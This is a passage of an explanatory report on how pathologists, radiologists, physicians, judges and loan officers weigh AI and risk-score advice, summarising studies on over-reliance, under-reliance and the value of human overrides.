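In 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts switched to the AI's side of the cutoff only 67 times. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases give the roughly 7% rate of overturned right answers, which is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong, which is one reason the result looks so much milder than Dratsch's.

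By this count, the experts lost a net nine right answers by joining the AI. Yet their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing the line, or worsen slightly and cross it. If the true figure is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% removes 15 points of error but was already on the correct side. If the true figure is 20%, an expert who moves from 22% to 27% adds only 5 points of error but turns a right answer into a wrong one. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on what the laboratory needs the estimate for.

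The AI's advice led experts to change a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Time pressure can make errors larger without making them more frequent, because a judgement counts as one wrong classification however far it ends past the cut-off. Suppose the true figure is 20%, an expert's first estimate is right, and the AI's estimate is 60%. If she moves 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate, she ends at 36%, an error of 16 points. If the countdown makes her move half of the way, she ends at 40%, an error of 20 points, but this still counts as one wrong classification.

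The evidence for larger errors is weak because Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically. The errors varied widely within each set of 19 cases, so a gap of 8.4 points could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when they had less time. Across all assisted estimates, a normalised measure of how far they moved towards the AI's figure rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54. This increase is modest, and a countdown on each image does not fully reproduce the pressure of a long queue of samples at the end of a shift.

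The AI also raised the experts' average confidence, from 3.30 when they worked alone to 3.64 with its help, on a scale from 1 to 5. They relied on it more in the cases where they felt surer of the answer they gave with its help. A pathologist's confidence after seeing the advice is therefore weak evidence that she has checked it.

### Why radiologists with AI did not gain

Rosbach and colleagues also noticed that the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first estimates, whether or not the suggestions were right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of such reluctance in a much larger experiment, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the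 patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up.

All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019 that used only the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can matter a great deal. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points towards pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

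The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the algorithm alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They also calculated that an ideal combination of the algorithm's predictions and a radiologist's own readings would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

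Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the algorithm's by 18.3%. They also took about 4% longer with the predictions. Access to the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average effect was small because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when it ruled out a condition with high confidence, and hurt when its confidence was low. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own assessment, but hurt those who were already confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the condition.

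Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. It uses log-odds, a way of writing a probability *p* as the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. They are convenient because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added together:

log-odds of final estimate = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds of own reading)

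An ideal reader would give full weight to her own reading (*d* = 1) and to whatever the AI's prediction adds to it (*b* = 1). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with an estimated *b* of 0.26 against a *d* of 0.88. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical case shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 10% while the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's figure is twice the usual rate, so it is evidence for the condition, worth +0.98 in log-odds. The radiologist's own reading is worth −2.20. With the estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for her own reading, her final estimate is 0.26 × 0.98 + 0.88 × (−2.20) = −1.68, or about 16%.

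Suppose a clinician estimates a 10% chance that a patient has a condition, sees that the AI's estimate is 40%, and raises hers slightly. Even this small change may be in the wrong direction. The AI may tend to give 40% for a type of harmless shadow that she recognised and had already allowed for. If only 8% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition, she should have lowered her estimate slightly. Similarly, a colleague's opinion of the same blurred image deserves less weight than a blood test, because the colleague is mostly looking at what she has already seen.

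Giving the AI too little weight would not explain the losses by itself. A radiologist who made only that mistake would move in the right direction but stop too early, so any decision she changed would change for the better. Treating the AI as independent can push her too far or the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' readings by what their model predicted and then measured what the AI had actually done to the error:

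| What the model predicts for a radiologist who treats the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| She moves in the right direction and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| She moves in the right direction but may go too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| She moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to about +0.2 points, which is practically no effect, because the large gains in a quarter of the readings were nearly offset by small losses in the rest.

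The same radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and let it mislead them when it had nothing useful to add, which makes it hard to say that a professional simply trusts AI too much or too little. Low trust does not seem to be the cause, since in a survey after the experiment only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Raising radiologists' trust might therefore increase *b* without helping them recognise when the AI's opinion merely repeats their own.

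Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. Radiologists also differed, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

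The experiment's panel of specialists could be wrong, and the researchers chose their statistical model after the experiment began and did not preregister it. But the main finding does not depend on that model, and the radiologists seem to have taken the task seriously. They were about as accurate as the doctors who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

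### When doctors do change their minds

Doctors can also fail to benefit from using a strong language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only those resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

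This looks like severe under-reliance, but the scores cannot show at which step the benefit was lost. A physician might have read the right diagnosis and rejected it, which would be under-reliance on advice. She might instead have asked a poor question and never seen the right diagnosis. In that case the problem is getting good advice from the model, and encouraging her to trust it more would not solve it.

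Another study avoided that difficulty by showing the advice to every physician. Goh, Bunning and colleagues, in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The patient was randomly either a white man or a Black woman. The physicians answered questions about the patient's urgency, risk and treatment, then read advice from GPT-4 and answered again. They were willing to revise their first answers, and the revised answers agreed better with established clinical guidelines.

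Physicians can evidently still change their minds after committing to an opinion. But the study compared each physician's answers before and after the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again. Measuring how much would require a comparison group that reconsidered the cases without advice. The improvement is also weak evidence of how these physicians would have handled bad advice, because the same willingness to change their minds could have led them to worse answers.

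The designs of these experiments partly explain which error each found. Qazi, Dratsch and Jabbour deliberately supplied wrong advice, so they were bound to find more of the harm it causes. Agarwal used a real algorithm that was better than most participants, which left more room for under-reliance.

### From written cases to working clinics

Most of the evidence on language models comes from written cases, in which someone has already chosen and arranged the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor has to gather those facts by deciding what to ask, noticing what the patient avoids and choosing which tests to order. Early advice from an AI may influence those choices. A wrong suggestion could stop her from collecting the evidence that would show it was wrong, while a good one could prompt a question she would have forgotten.

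*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to these conditions. In this randomised study, an AI made suggestions during spoken consultations, while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas. The study also reports signs of over-reliance, although the consultations were simulated. The paper argues that the value of diagnostic AI may depend on how its output fits into a doctor's reasoning as well as on how capable the model is.

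Working clinics also differ from experiments in how often the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If a clinic's tool were wrong once in 50 cases, each doctor would see fewer harmful suggestions, and the total harm could be much smaller than the experiments imply. But long runs of good advice might make doctors check less, so each wrong suggestion would be more likely to get through. A trial with many planted errors cannot show which effect is larger.

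Many machines that make electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultations, describes an older study of real patients in whom the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots.

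This override rate is unusually informative because the researchers knew that the computer was wrong. Clinicians caught about three in four errors, but the ones they missed exposed patients to drugs they did not need. The rate measures only over-reliance. Doctors who overrode every diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, right or wrong, would have caught all of these errors but left many other patients untreated.

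Hospital records rarely show which recommendations were wrong, so override rates in ordinary practice are hard to interpret. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing patients' outcomes with and without the tool. But a trial alone cannot show whether a disappointing result came from a weak tool, from doctors who ignored good advice or from doctors who followed bad advice.

Hospitals often rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. In a brief on diagnostic safety, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. The electrocardiogram study suggests how this safeguard can work most of the time and still miss a substantial number of errors.

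Some rejection of AI never appears in override rates because it happens before any doctor receives a recommendation. Medicine@Brown reports that Brown Emergency Medicine, a US group of emergency doctors, tried an algorithm meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but never used it to direct patient care and eventually dropped it. Jared Anderson, the group's director of informatics, said they had no compelling reason to think the algorithm was better than traditional screening, and that its decisions made little sense when they tried to interpret them.

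This was disuse, but not necessarily a mistake. If the older screening worked just as well, the group lost nothing by keeping it. If the algorithm would have found septic patients sooner, the decision harmed those patients, and records of overrides would not show that harm. Hospitals that want to use a revised version of the algorithm face another obstacle, because users are advised to train it on local patients, which takes time and staff that an emergency department may not have.

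## How do judges weigh risk scores and AI tools?

Many US courts give judges a risk score for each defendant, whether or not the judge asked for one. Researchers can therefore study thousands of real decisions in which judges saw the same kind of advice and were free to reject it.

### What the judge sees

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for the outcome of the case at home or in jail. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The tool usually assigns points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, adds them up, and converts the total into one of a few risk levels.

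*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied such a tool in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, for the risks of missing court and of a new arrest. The report recommended detention for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, who made up about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

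The same report included facts the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant might be a danger to others. The judge could release the defendant outright, set conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, set bail, or order detention. By law, the judge was to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, since guilt and deserved punishment would be decided later.

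Judges in this city had little of the soft information that comes from talking to defendants. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the report. Hearings took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes, and most judges asked the defendant no questions.

### Were the overrides any good?

The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because the tool rarely recommended detention, slightly more than half of all overrides still kept someone in jail whom the tool had recommended releasing. Some of those defendants stayed in jail because they could not pay bail, which the researchers counted as detention. The judges did pay attention to the tool, as their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

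It is harder to tell whether the overrides were right. A judge's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest, isn't enough to show this, because a strict judge may have a low rate only because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, they compare her misconduct rate with the rate for the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If she replaced some of those 80 with higher-scoring defendants, her rate will be lower than the tool's if she chose well and higher if she chose badly.

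The selective-labels problem arises again here, because the judge will have jailed some of the 80 people with the lowest scores. The researchers could get around it because defendants who arrived at the same time and place went to different judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released must be close to the rate for all defendants below that score.

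For each group, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against her defendants' misconduct rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The lines gave misconduct rates of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the tool recommended releasing. The researchers repeated this at other cut-off scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool's recommendations at each judge's own release rate.

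On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. These shares are imprecise. The standard error on the 90% figure is 6.1 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

The results also suggest, surprisingly, that the defendants judges jailed were less risky on average than those they released. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate, but it would have raised the number of people who missed court or were arrested again from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

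The comparison is fair only if the judges were trying to do what the law asked of them. For example, a judge who cared mostly about preventing violence might look unskilled because she ignored the risk of missed court dates. The results hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

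### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so this result could be due to chance.

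The estimates for individual judges were noisy, so these comparisons are between the judges who very probably did worse than the tool and all the rest. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges, because performance in the earlier half of each judge's cases predicted performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers adjusted for noise.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or about whom a pretrial officer had raised concerns, although both facts predicted misconduct.

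At the same risk score, weaker judges also set bail 9.9 percentage points more often. The report did not include what a defendant could afford, so a judge who set bail was partly guessing who would go free. Better judges more often chose conditions such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race.

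The researchers also examined how judges' release decisions changed after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not change noticeably. The tool rated most of the additional defendants detained after such cases as low-risk.

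So the same freedom to override let a few judges use relevant facts, but most used it to act on irrelevant ones. Legal duties of human oversight are based on the hope that the person making the final decision will improve it, but in this city that depended on which judge was on shift.

### The trial in Dane County

All 62 of these judges saw the score, so the study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of giving judges a score. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of its cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses nine factors, including the defendant's age and earlier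 convictions, but not race or gender. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, where the defendant has to deposit money to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

The tool's recommendation changed few decisions. The judge's decision matched it in 76% of cases when the judge could see it and 70% when the judge could not. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the tool recommended it in more than a third.

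Randomisation lets the researchers compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without the tool, even though they do not know whether people who had to post bail would have come to court on a signature bond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 come to court and 150 do not. With the tool, the judge gives bonds to 760, of whom 615 come to court and 145 do not. Because defendants are assigned at random, about the same number in each half would come to court if given a bond. With the tool, the judge therefore makes about 15 fewer unnecessary demands for bail and gives 5 fewer bonds to people who fail to appear, which is about 20 fewer errors in all. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of errors in either half.

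The estimated differences in missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes were all too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. However, they analysed interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

They then asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. No defendant in the trial was in that position, so they could only calculate a range for the difference, using the best and worst possible values for the unknown outcomes. Even so, the tool would clearly have required cash bail from more people who did not need it, particularly among non-white defendants, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. Replacing the judge with a language model also made the decisions less accurate, although a result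 from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, but the algorithm did worse than the judge in Dane County. This difference could come from the studies' methods alone, as an invented example shows. In the example, 25 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released and, for simplicity, everyone who has to post cash bail stays in jail.

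| | Judge | Tool as designed | Tool at the judge's release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants who must post cash bail | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Mistaken releases | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| Unnecessary bail | 15 | 24 | 13 |
| Total errors | 30 | 36 | 26 |
| Misconduct among those released | 20% | 19% | 17% |

Ben-Michael's comparison uses the first two columns, where the judge does better, with 30 errors against 36. Angelova's uses the first and third, where the judge does worse, with a misconduct rate of 20% against 17%. In this example, the tool ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its designers set the cut-off so low that it requires bail from too many people. A court with these results might do best to keep the tool and raise the cut-off. The published comparisons don't show that this happened in Dane County, but the real tool there was also harsher than the judge.

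The answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues add them up as follows, where the weight is the cost of one unnecessary demand for bail relative to one mistaken release:

total cost = mistaken releases + weight × unnecessary bail

With a weight of 1, the judge in the example has a weighted error of 30 and the tool as designed has 36. With a weight of 0.2, the judge has 18 and the tool has 16.8, so the tool does better. The two are equal at a weight of one third. In the real trial, the judge's decisions were preferable when unnecessary bail was given a high weight. Statistics cannot settle what the weight should be, because that depends on how much harm a person suffers in jail and how much harm a released person might do.

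The two studies also counted different outcomes as errors. Angelova and colleagues treated any missed court date or new arrest as misconduct. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested each outcome separately, which disadvantages a tool whose recommendation combines them. Only 5% of defendants in Dane County went on to commit a new violent crime. If the tool recommended cash bail because a defendant often missed court, and the defendant then committed no violent crime, the test for violent crime counted the recommendation as an error.

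Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding cases with and without the tool, so their results may reflect the skill of only a few judges, or even one. A judge from the best tenth in Angelova's city might also have beaten the tool. The two studies cover only two places and two tools, so neither shows how a typical American judge compares with a typical risk score.

The Dane County trial provides stronger evidence than Angelova's study about whether seeing a score helps, because random assignment requires fewer assumptions than extrapolating from the records of 62 judges. Angelova's study is much better for measuring how much judges differ. The findings are compatible, since a score may do little for judges who mostly decide as they would have without it, even if following it more closely would help many of them.

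### Ignoring a tool and disagreeing with it

In pretrial hearings, the law gives judges one aim, so researchers can at least try to check judges' overrides of risk scores against what happened. At sentencing, judges may also consider what punishment the offender deserves. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who used a risk tool for sentencing. Dasha Pruss writes in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) that following this tool strictly would have led to longer sentences for young people, but that judges systematically departed from it, which reduced some of its potential harms and benefits.

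A test based only on reoffending would count much of that leniency as a mistake. But a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old and still think that his youth makes him less to blame. She would then be overriding the score for a reason other than risk, so better predictions would not change her mind.

Other departures are harder to defend. Judges who used the Virginia tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. In Kentucky, according to Pruss, judges more often ignored recommendations for leniency when the defendant was Black, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew after the tool was introduced. But about a third of the judges in Angelova's city had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm when they compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and accurate judges tended to be fairer.

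Pruss mainly studied Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance that an offender will be convicted again within three years of release from prison. In early 2020, the state told its criminal courts to consult the tool because it wanted to find people who could safely receive alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials and found that judges routinely ignored it, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time".

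Few of the judges objected to algorithms in general. Most wanted more data when they sentenced people, and even judges who described themselves as "cheerleaders" for risk tools dismissed this one. Many worried about racial bias or overlooking the individual defendant, but Pruss found these were secondary reasons.

The main reason was that the tool gave judges little useful information. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores from what judges saw. For offenders at low or high risk, the tool only suggested ordering more information, usually a report by a probation officer. In many counties, judges could get the same information by talking to the defendant. In others, the report already included a separate risk assessment. Getting a report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some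 computer program said so".

Some judges had never seen the recommendations, and one did not know whether to expect them in an email or "a winter weather alert". A judge who has never seen a recommendation has not meaningfully overridden it, because a considered override requires knowing what the tool recommends and having a reason to do something else. If judges read good advice and reject it, they may need evidence about how well it works. If they never read it, the court may only need to put it where they will look. And if the advice contains nothing useful, as many of the judges thought, they lose nothing by ignoring it.

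Court records can easily hide whether a judge considered a tool's recommendation before departing from it or ignored it. In Dane County, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond in 57% of cases where the recommendation was hidden and 48% where it was visible. A judge who never read the reports would therefore have appeared to reject about 57% of the bail recommendations. An official who saw only the 48% figure might wrongly conclude that the judge had weighed and rejected nearly half of them.

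Recommendations can also influence a judge who learns nothing new from them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* finds signs that they change how serious the consequences of a decision are for the judge.

### Language models in judges' chambers

Risk tools address the decision itself, whereas judges use language models mostly to prepare for it. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 61.6% of those who replied had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

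Among the 110 judges who answered the question, the most common use of AI was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only five judges (4.5%) said they used AI to "inform decisions", and two (1.8%) said they used it to "make decisions".

The low figures partly depend on what judges count as AI use. Fifteen said they did not use AI in their work, although they had just reported using one of the listed tools at least rarely. Legal research informs decisions even if a judge does not describe it that way. One respondent used AI on broad questions to help find the right precedent. If the AI leaves out the most important case and the judge does not look further, the judge makes an omission error that the ruling will not reveal.

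The survey has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which does not account for who chose to reply. Judges with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer, and some judges may have been reluctant to admit using it. The seven answers about using AI to inform and make decisions are far too few to show how common such use is among the 1,738 judges in the population.

Judges also rely on AI indirectly, through their staff. Nearly 40% said others in their chambers used it for legal research, and some did not know whether their staff used it. About a fifth formally prohibited AI, and a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which did not exist.

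That clerk was only experimenting, but in 2025 errors of this kind appeared in two published federal orders. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

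These were commission errors, since the wrong material went into the orders. But by the judges' own accounts, neither knew that AI had been used, so the errors do not show a judge weighing AI advice badly. Each judge relied on a member of staff who had relied on AI. Even a judge who distrusts AI completely can sign an order containing its mistakes if she trusts her clerk and the clerk does not check.

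Lawyers and people representing themselves have made many more such errors than judges have. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred court cases worldwide in which someone had submitted material that an AI had made up. This count doesn't give an error rate, because no one knows how many filings used AI without a problem. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. An invented case is relatively easy to catch because an opponent who looks it up will find nothing, but a real case that an AI has summarised wrongly is more likely to get past both the opponent and the judge.

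## When do loan officers and caseworkers improve on the algorithm?

The judges in the city Angelova studied mostly decided before the hearing, and most asked the defendant no questions. By contrast, loan officers at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, spend about half an hour talking to each applicant. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this lender's records to study when officers who have talked to the applicant do better than the AI that advises them.

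### How the officer and the AI share the decision

When someone applies for a loan, a customer officer collects personal details and the business's financial statements. The AI combines these with more than 20,000 other variables, from sources such as the national credit registry and records of the applicant's spending. It then produces a report with a recommendation to approve or reject the loan and, in either case, an amount, an interest rate and a term.

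The lender assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online. The loan officer can accept the AI's recommendation, change any of its terms, or approve an applicant the AI would have rejected. She must record her reasons and anything new she learned in the meeting.

The main argument for letting loan officers depart from the algorithm's advice is that they can use soft information, whereas a model learns from facts that a lender can record in the same form for thousands of borrowers. One officer in Zhejiang noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of home renovations that were now finished. Another wrote that a borrower expected a lawsuit to end within two months, after which money would start coming in again. Rising debt and a lawsuit both look bad on record, and the lender's database may have no field for the explanation.

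But the officer may believe a false explanation, or be kinder to applicants she likes. Some of the model's 20,000 variables may also be correlated with what she learns from talking to applicants, and so serve as a substitute for it. A conversation is likely to add less when the model has more data.

### A randomised test of discretion

Companies that let customers pay weeks after delivery are also lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 such companies, which together had close to 500,000 customers. All subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that pools its members' payment records. The platform uses a neural network to score each customer from 0 to 100 and recommend how much credit to offer.

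At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended credit limit. They were told by email and in an online seminar to use it if they had private information about a customer. The other half still saw a fixed limit, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Lenders had some freedom to depart from the fixed number. Before the experiment, their actual loans differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. But many lenders had to file the platform's report when they approved a loan, and some needed a manager's permission to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, which made departures easier. The experiment therefore compares lending with more discretion to lending with less, rather than human decisions to an algorithm's.

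Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommendation by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

To judge these changes, the researchers held each lender's December mix of customers fixed and tracked how those customers paid in January and February. In a hypothetical example, two customers each pay 6% of their bills late in December, then one improves to 2% and the other worsens to 10%. A lender that had split its credit equally between them would still receive 6% of its money late, but one that had given three quarters of its credit to the customer who improved would receive only 4% late.

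By this test, the lenders with the slider had a 13% larger fall in payment defaults. "Default" here mostly means mild lateness, since the researchers counted bills up to 30 days past due. These lenders also sent fewer debts to collection agencies, and their customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate agency, improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

Almost all of the benefit of extra discretion came from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, it made no detectable difference. Costello and colleagues conclude that models now capture some information that only well-informed lenders used to have. Social media accounts may also just indicate that a business leaves more records of every kind.

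The lenders' discretion made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. But lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders across all their customers. A supplier may accept some late payment to win business from a rival, and a model trained only to predict late payment would count this as an error. This explanation is a guess, because the order figures don't show which customers placed the extra orders.

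The effect on payments comes from only two months of data. The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. The lenders with the slider also received a reminder to think about what they knew, so the reminder, rather than the extra freedom, could explain some of the improvement. Suppliers visit their customers and see their orders, so they probably have more soft information than a bank.

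### A lender that brought its officers back

At the Zhejiang lender, loan officers made lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then hired new officers to decide with the AI's advice. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, which limited how much the AI could raise rates to offset risk, and competition was pushing the lender to serve a wider range of small businesses.

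Comparing profits across these periods would not show what the officers contributed, because too much else changed. Chen and colleagues instead took 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the AI's terms.

The officers lent more than the AI recommended (CNY 161,846 on average, compared with CNY 126,947) and charged less interest (14.51%, compared with 18.15%). The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of these loans. The average profit was CNY 13,153 per loan, compared with an estimated CNY 12,109 on the AI's terms. The officers increased profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount borrowed, but they reduced it on about 43% of loans.

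The average gain is less impressive than it looks because of how Chen and colleagues had to estimate the AI's profit. In one of their examples, the AI recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew CNY 100,000. They assume that with half the limit he would have drawn half as much, CNY 50,000, and been just as likely to repay. The estimated profit is then CNY 5,933 on the officer's terms and CNY 3,491 on the AI's, so they credit the officer with the difference of CNY 2,442, or 2.44% of the loan.

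The officer earned more here by lending twice as much to someone who repaid. Under the AI's lower limit, the lender could have lent the other CNY 50,000 to somebody else, but the calculation leaves out any profit from doing so. It also assumes that a smaller loan would have been no safer, which leaves out any benefit from the AI's caution. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the AI's limit, most of their results became weaker.

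The study is more useful for showing when officers do better or worse. The table lists how much their contribution differed between loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount borrowed |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.4 |
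| Officer wrote unusually long comments | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +0.2 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.0 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approving loans | −0.7 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | −0.6 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
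| Officer decided just before or after a public holiday | −0.4 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.2 |

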